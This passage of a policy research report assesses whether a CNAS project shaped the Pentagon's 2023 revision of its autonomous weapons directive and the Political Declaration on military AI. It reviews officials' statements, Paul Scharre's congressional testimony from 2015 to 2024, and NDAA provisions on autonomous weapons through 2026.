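Depp also wrote in his April 2023 article, when the United States was the only signatory, that the Declaration "could easily die on the vine" without significant American effort. This is the line most often associated with CNAS's view of the Declaration, but it was his own judgment, since CNAS takes no institutional positions. A year later he thought the new endorsements had solved that problem. He wanted the United States to recruit more countries and to pursue the dropped nuclear clause with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council.

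The State Department brought together 161 participants from 60 countries on 19 and 20 March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). By then 54 states had endorsed the Declaration. They planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

The United States and China made the nuclear commitment separately from the Declaration, affirming on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly later noted their statement in a resolution. Scharre and Depp (2026) call the statement a valuable first step and say they had argued for it. The National Security Commission on AI had also recommended seeking such a commitment from China and Russia in 2021, as Scharre pointed out at a CNAS event that March.

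The diplomacy appears to have lapsed under the Trump administration. There is no clear public record of the United States renouncing the Declaration or convening its endorsers in 2025 or 2026. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 countries endorsed the closing document, compared with about 60 at each of the first two. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that the United States and China declined to endorse it and sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Israel and Russia also refused.

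The summit documents are separate from the Declaration, so declining to sign a summit document did not mean withdrawing from the Declaration. But Horowitz and Kahn described the Declaration's work helping other militaries build expertise as "previously done" and suggested that middle powers take over some of it through the REAIM summits.

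## What those involved said, in public and to Congress

The officials who reissued the directive in January 2023 said that it was due for an update and that both technology and the Pentagon had changed over the previous decade. None of their published explanations mentions CNAS.

Horowitz briefed reporters on 25 January, shortly before the release. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, he called the new version "not a major policy change". He said its aims included making sure that people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the directive in the same way, and incorporating the department's newer AI policies. In remarks quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, he said that the ten-year rule obliged the department to act and that the release "was driven by the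 timelines of DoD bureaucracy". The Pentagon's news story, by Garamone, also gave changes in the security environment as a reason, and quoted a second, unnamed official who called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

Officials have reasons to play down a change like this. Calling it a "clarification" avoids alarming campaigners or the people running weapons programmes, and some of the edits did loosen the rules. But Horowitz had said much the same in May 2022, when he had no new text to defend. He told Breaking Defense that the directive's approach "remains sound", and he expected updates and clarifications but little change to the core. He did not mention CNAS in January 2023, but that proves little because officials rarely thank think tanks at press briefings.

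Horowitz also acknowledged that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, meaning laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. In early 2023 the most advanced projects, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experimental. That may help explain why, according to the Pentagon, no weapon had needed a senior review by 2019. Breaking Defense pointed out that some weapons might instead have qualified for review and received waivers, and that outsiders had no way to tell whether any had.

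### Scharre's explanation

Scharre, who had left government years earlier, also attributed the update to the fixed timeline. He thought the update's main effect was to make the review process usable. He told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review for certain weapons but didn't explain how to start one or whom to talk to. The new one, he said, was "putting in place the mechanics to actually execute these review processes".

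This account is more believable because it does not flatter him. His own working group had written the version that left people unsure what to do. He described the revision as fixing an unclear procedure, though he could have presented it as a success for CNAS's ideas.

People with different politics agreed with him about the directive's effect. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association saw it as a "green light" for commanders and project managers, who would now know which requirements they had to meet. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected to the directive because it helped the United States develop autonomous weapons. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University thought the new working group could be useful, depending on who sat on it.

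### Who claims credit

The government, CNAS and the project's funder do not appear to have publicly credited the project with either policy. Scharre's CNAS biography, *Paul Scharre*, mentions his role in the original directive but none in the 2023 revision.

CNAS's silence is stronger evidence than Horowitz's that the project did not play a large part in the directive or the Declaration. Think tanks and their funders gain from showing that their work changed something, and CNAS's researchers sometimes point to their successes. Scharre and Depp, for example, said that they had argued for the American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons before it was made. If the project had played a large part, somebody at CNAS would probably have mentioned it by now. This isn't conclusive, because CNAS may have reported more to its funder in private, and researchers who advise officials in confidence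 have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Scharre before Congress

Scharre testified to congressional bodies at least seven times between 2015 and 2024.

| Date | Body | Subject | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2015 | Senate Armed Services Committee | The future of warfare | Seven years before the revised directive |
| 15 March 2017 | Senate Armed Services subcommittee on Airland | Equipping the Army and Air Force | Nearly six years before |
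| 9 January 2018 | House Armed Services subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities | China's work on new technologies | Five years before |
| 30 January 2018 | House Armed Services Committee | Readiness for future wars | Five years before |
| 22 May 2018 | Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body | AI and human rights | Over four years before |
| 19 October 2023 | House Armed Services subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation | The Replicator drone programme | Nine months after the directive, two weeks before the Declaration's relaunch |
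| 12 March 2024 | Senate Armed Services Committee | Global security and military technology | After both policies |

The first five of these hearings took place years before the project launched in August 2022, and the last two took place after the directive's release. The October 2023 hearing preceded the final version of the Declaration by only 13 days, and Scharre's written statement does not discuss the Declaration.

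The 2015 hearing is the closest to the directive's subject. In his statement, *Future of Warfare* (Scharre, 2015), Scharre told senators that autonomous systems react faster than people but are "brittle", meaning that they can fail suddenly and badly in conditions their designers did not anticipate. His example was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe nearly 10 per cent off the US stock market within minutes. At least 30 countries already had automated defences against rockets and missiles, and in 2003 the automation in the American Patriot system had contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. He suggested that "human circuit breakers" might be worth having even if they slowed a system down. He also recommended realistic training and better controls for operators, but conceded that there was no easy answer.

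He has kept using the comparison with financial markets. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he asked whether military systems could accidentally start a "flash war" too fast for people to control.

The 2023 directive follows the 2015 testimony only loosely. It keeps the first version's standard of human judgment but is more permissive about weapons like Patriot, as Scharre pointed out to Breaking Defense. The first version exempted such defences from senior review, and the second extends the exemption to networked ones whose human supervisor is elsewhere. If the network went down, the weapon could still fire with nobody able to see what it was doing. That might save lives in a missile attack, or lead to deaths if the system malfunctioned.

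In most of his other testimony, Scharre asked for more autonomous systems, and sooner. In *Future of All Arms Warfare in the 21st Century* (Scharre, 2017), he said the Air Force's most serious gap was its lack of a stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft. He also wanted the Army to spend more on ground robots, including armed ones. Ten months later, in *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare* (Scharre, 2018), he complained that the services accepted uncrewed aircraft for support jobs but resisted them for combat. He wanted speed to be the main goal of Pentagon procurement reform, but advised against starting to buy a major new weapon until the technology was mature.

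The two remaining statements from 2018 have little to do with weapons. CNAS's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2018) covers Chinese progress in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2018) deals with surveillance and how dissidents might use the same tools against repressive states.

By October 2023 the Pentagon had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in battle, within 18 to 24 months. Scharre strongly backed it in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (Scharre, 2023) and said the department should have done so a decade earlier. Directive 3000.09 appears in his statement only in his curriculum vitae. Another witness, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, brought up the new rules, according to the transcript, *Can It Work?* (House Armed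 Services Committee, 2024). He warned that Replicator would need complicated command-and-control arrangements so that operators could decide whether a system used lethal force. In March 2024, in *Preserving U.S. Military Advantage Amid Rapid Technological Change* (Scharre, 2024), Scharre noted that the Defense Department's share of the world's research spending had fallen from 36 per cent in 1960 to 3 per cent, and urged it to adopt commercial technology faster.

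None of Scharre's seven written statements to Congress recommends changing the directive's senior review, definitions or testing rules. In 2015 he called for more experimentation, but he meant units trying out new ways of fighting, not checking that a weapon works safely. CNAS's views on safe military AI appear more in its reports than in his testimony.

### What Congress did

Congress has since begun to legislate on the directive through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal year 2026 act added legal reviews to those reports and separately requires the disclosure of waivers. Its text appears in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

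If the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, the secretary of defense now has 30 days to tell the congressional defence committees. The notice must describe the weapon or technology, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. It is unclassified but can have a classified annex. Congress cannot block a waiver under this section. The duty to notify also applies to "any successor directive", so the rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered will not end it.

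The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also spell out some of what that judgment requires, including that operators can supervise and stop a system and that the system records how it selected targets. But it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these systems work against an enemy who adapts. The department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

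| Provision | Closest point in Scharre's written testimony | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on approvals, including legal reviews (law) | None | Unclear |
| Notice of waivers (law) | None | Human Rights Watch had criticised the waiver |
| Human judgment and senior review (Senate draft) | None | The directive |
| Means to intervene or shut a system down (Senate draft) | "Human circuit breakers", 2015 | The Pentagon's "governable" principle, 2020 |
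| Central record of failures and near misses (Senate draft) | Warned of failures in 2015 but proposed no record | Unclear |
| No use of AI in a decision to launch nuclear weapons (Senate draft) | None | A bipartisan proposal in Congress, 2023 |

The clearest link to Scharre is the phrase about human judgment. If Congress enacts it, words he helped draft as a Pentagon official in 2012 will become law. But CNAS had no part in the 2012 drafting, and senators could have found the phrase in the Pentagon's published policy. An invitation to testify gives a witness a chance to persuade a committee, but it doesn't show that anyone took his advice. The Arms Control Association traces most of the Senate text to a bill that two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced two days before the committee finished. Much of the rest came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.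 It is not clear who advised any of these legislators.

Many others asked for similar measures, and some wanted more. In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter urging both armed services committees to guarantee that service members make the final decision on using lethal autonomous weapons. The signers included a former general counsel of the Army and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI policy. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a House bill of 17 July would bar intentionally lethal strikes without "meaningful human oversight" or a human decision-maker in the loop, and would make appropriate levels of human judgment a legal requirement. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails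 on Military Use of AI* called for strong safeguards in the 2027 act, which was still unfinished when the piece appeared in late October.

### Outside government in 2026

Horowitz, a professor and now also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, found more continuity than change between NSPM-11 and the Biden memorandum it replaced in his half of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He approved of the new memo's emphasis on a human chain of command in which commanders answer for how their forces use AI. But he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out such a policy, and he urged Congress to keep watching closely. His co-author, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wanted Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon issued them.

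Horowitz thought updating the directive made sense because the technology was changing so fast, but that the value of an update would depend on what it contained. He also suggested that a new version could be easier for the public to understand. Making the directive clear to outsiders had been one of his stated aims in 2023, so he seems to think the revision he oversaw only partly achieved this.

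In 2026, Scharre publicly raised both concerns from his testimony. In an essay dated 23 June, which a blog reposted under his name, Scharre (2026) warns that the United States is losing its technological lead in an age of drones and AI, and calls the conflict with Iran the country's first experience of this kind of war. In August, he discussed on CNN the dangers of handing targeting over to machines and what other countries could do to prevent the worst outcomes, according to CNAS's *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026).
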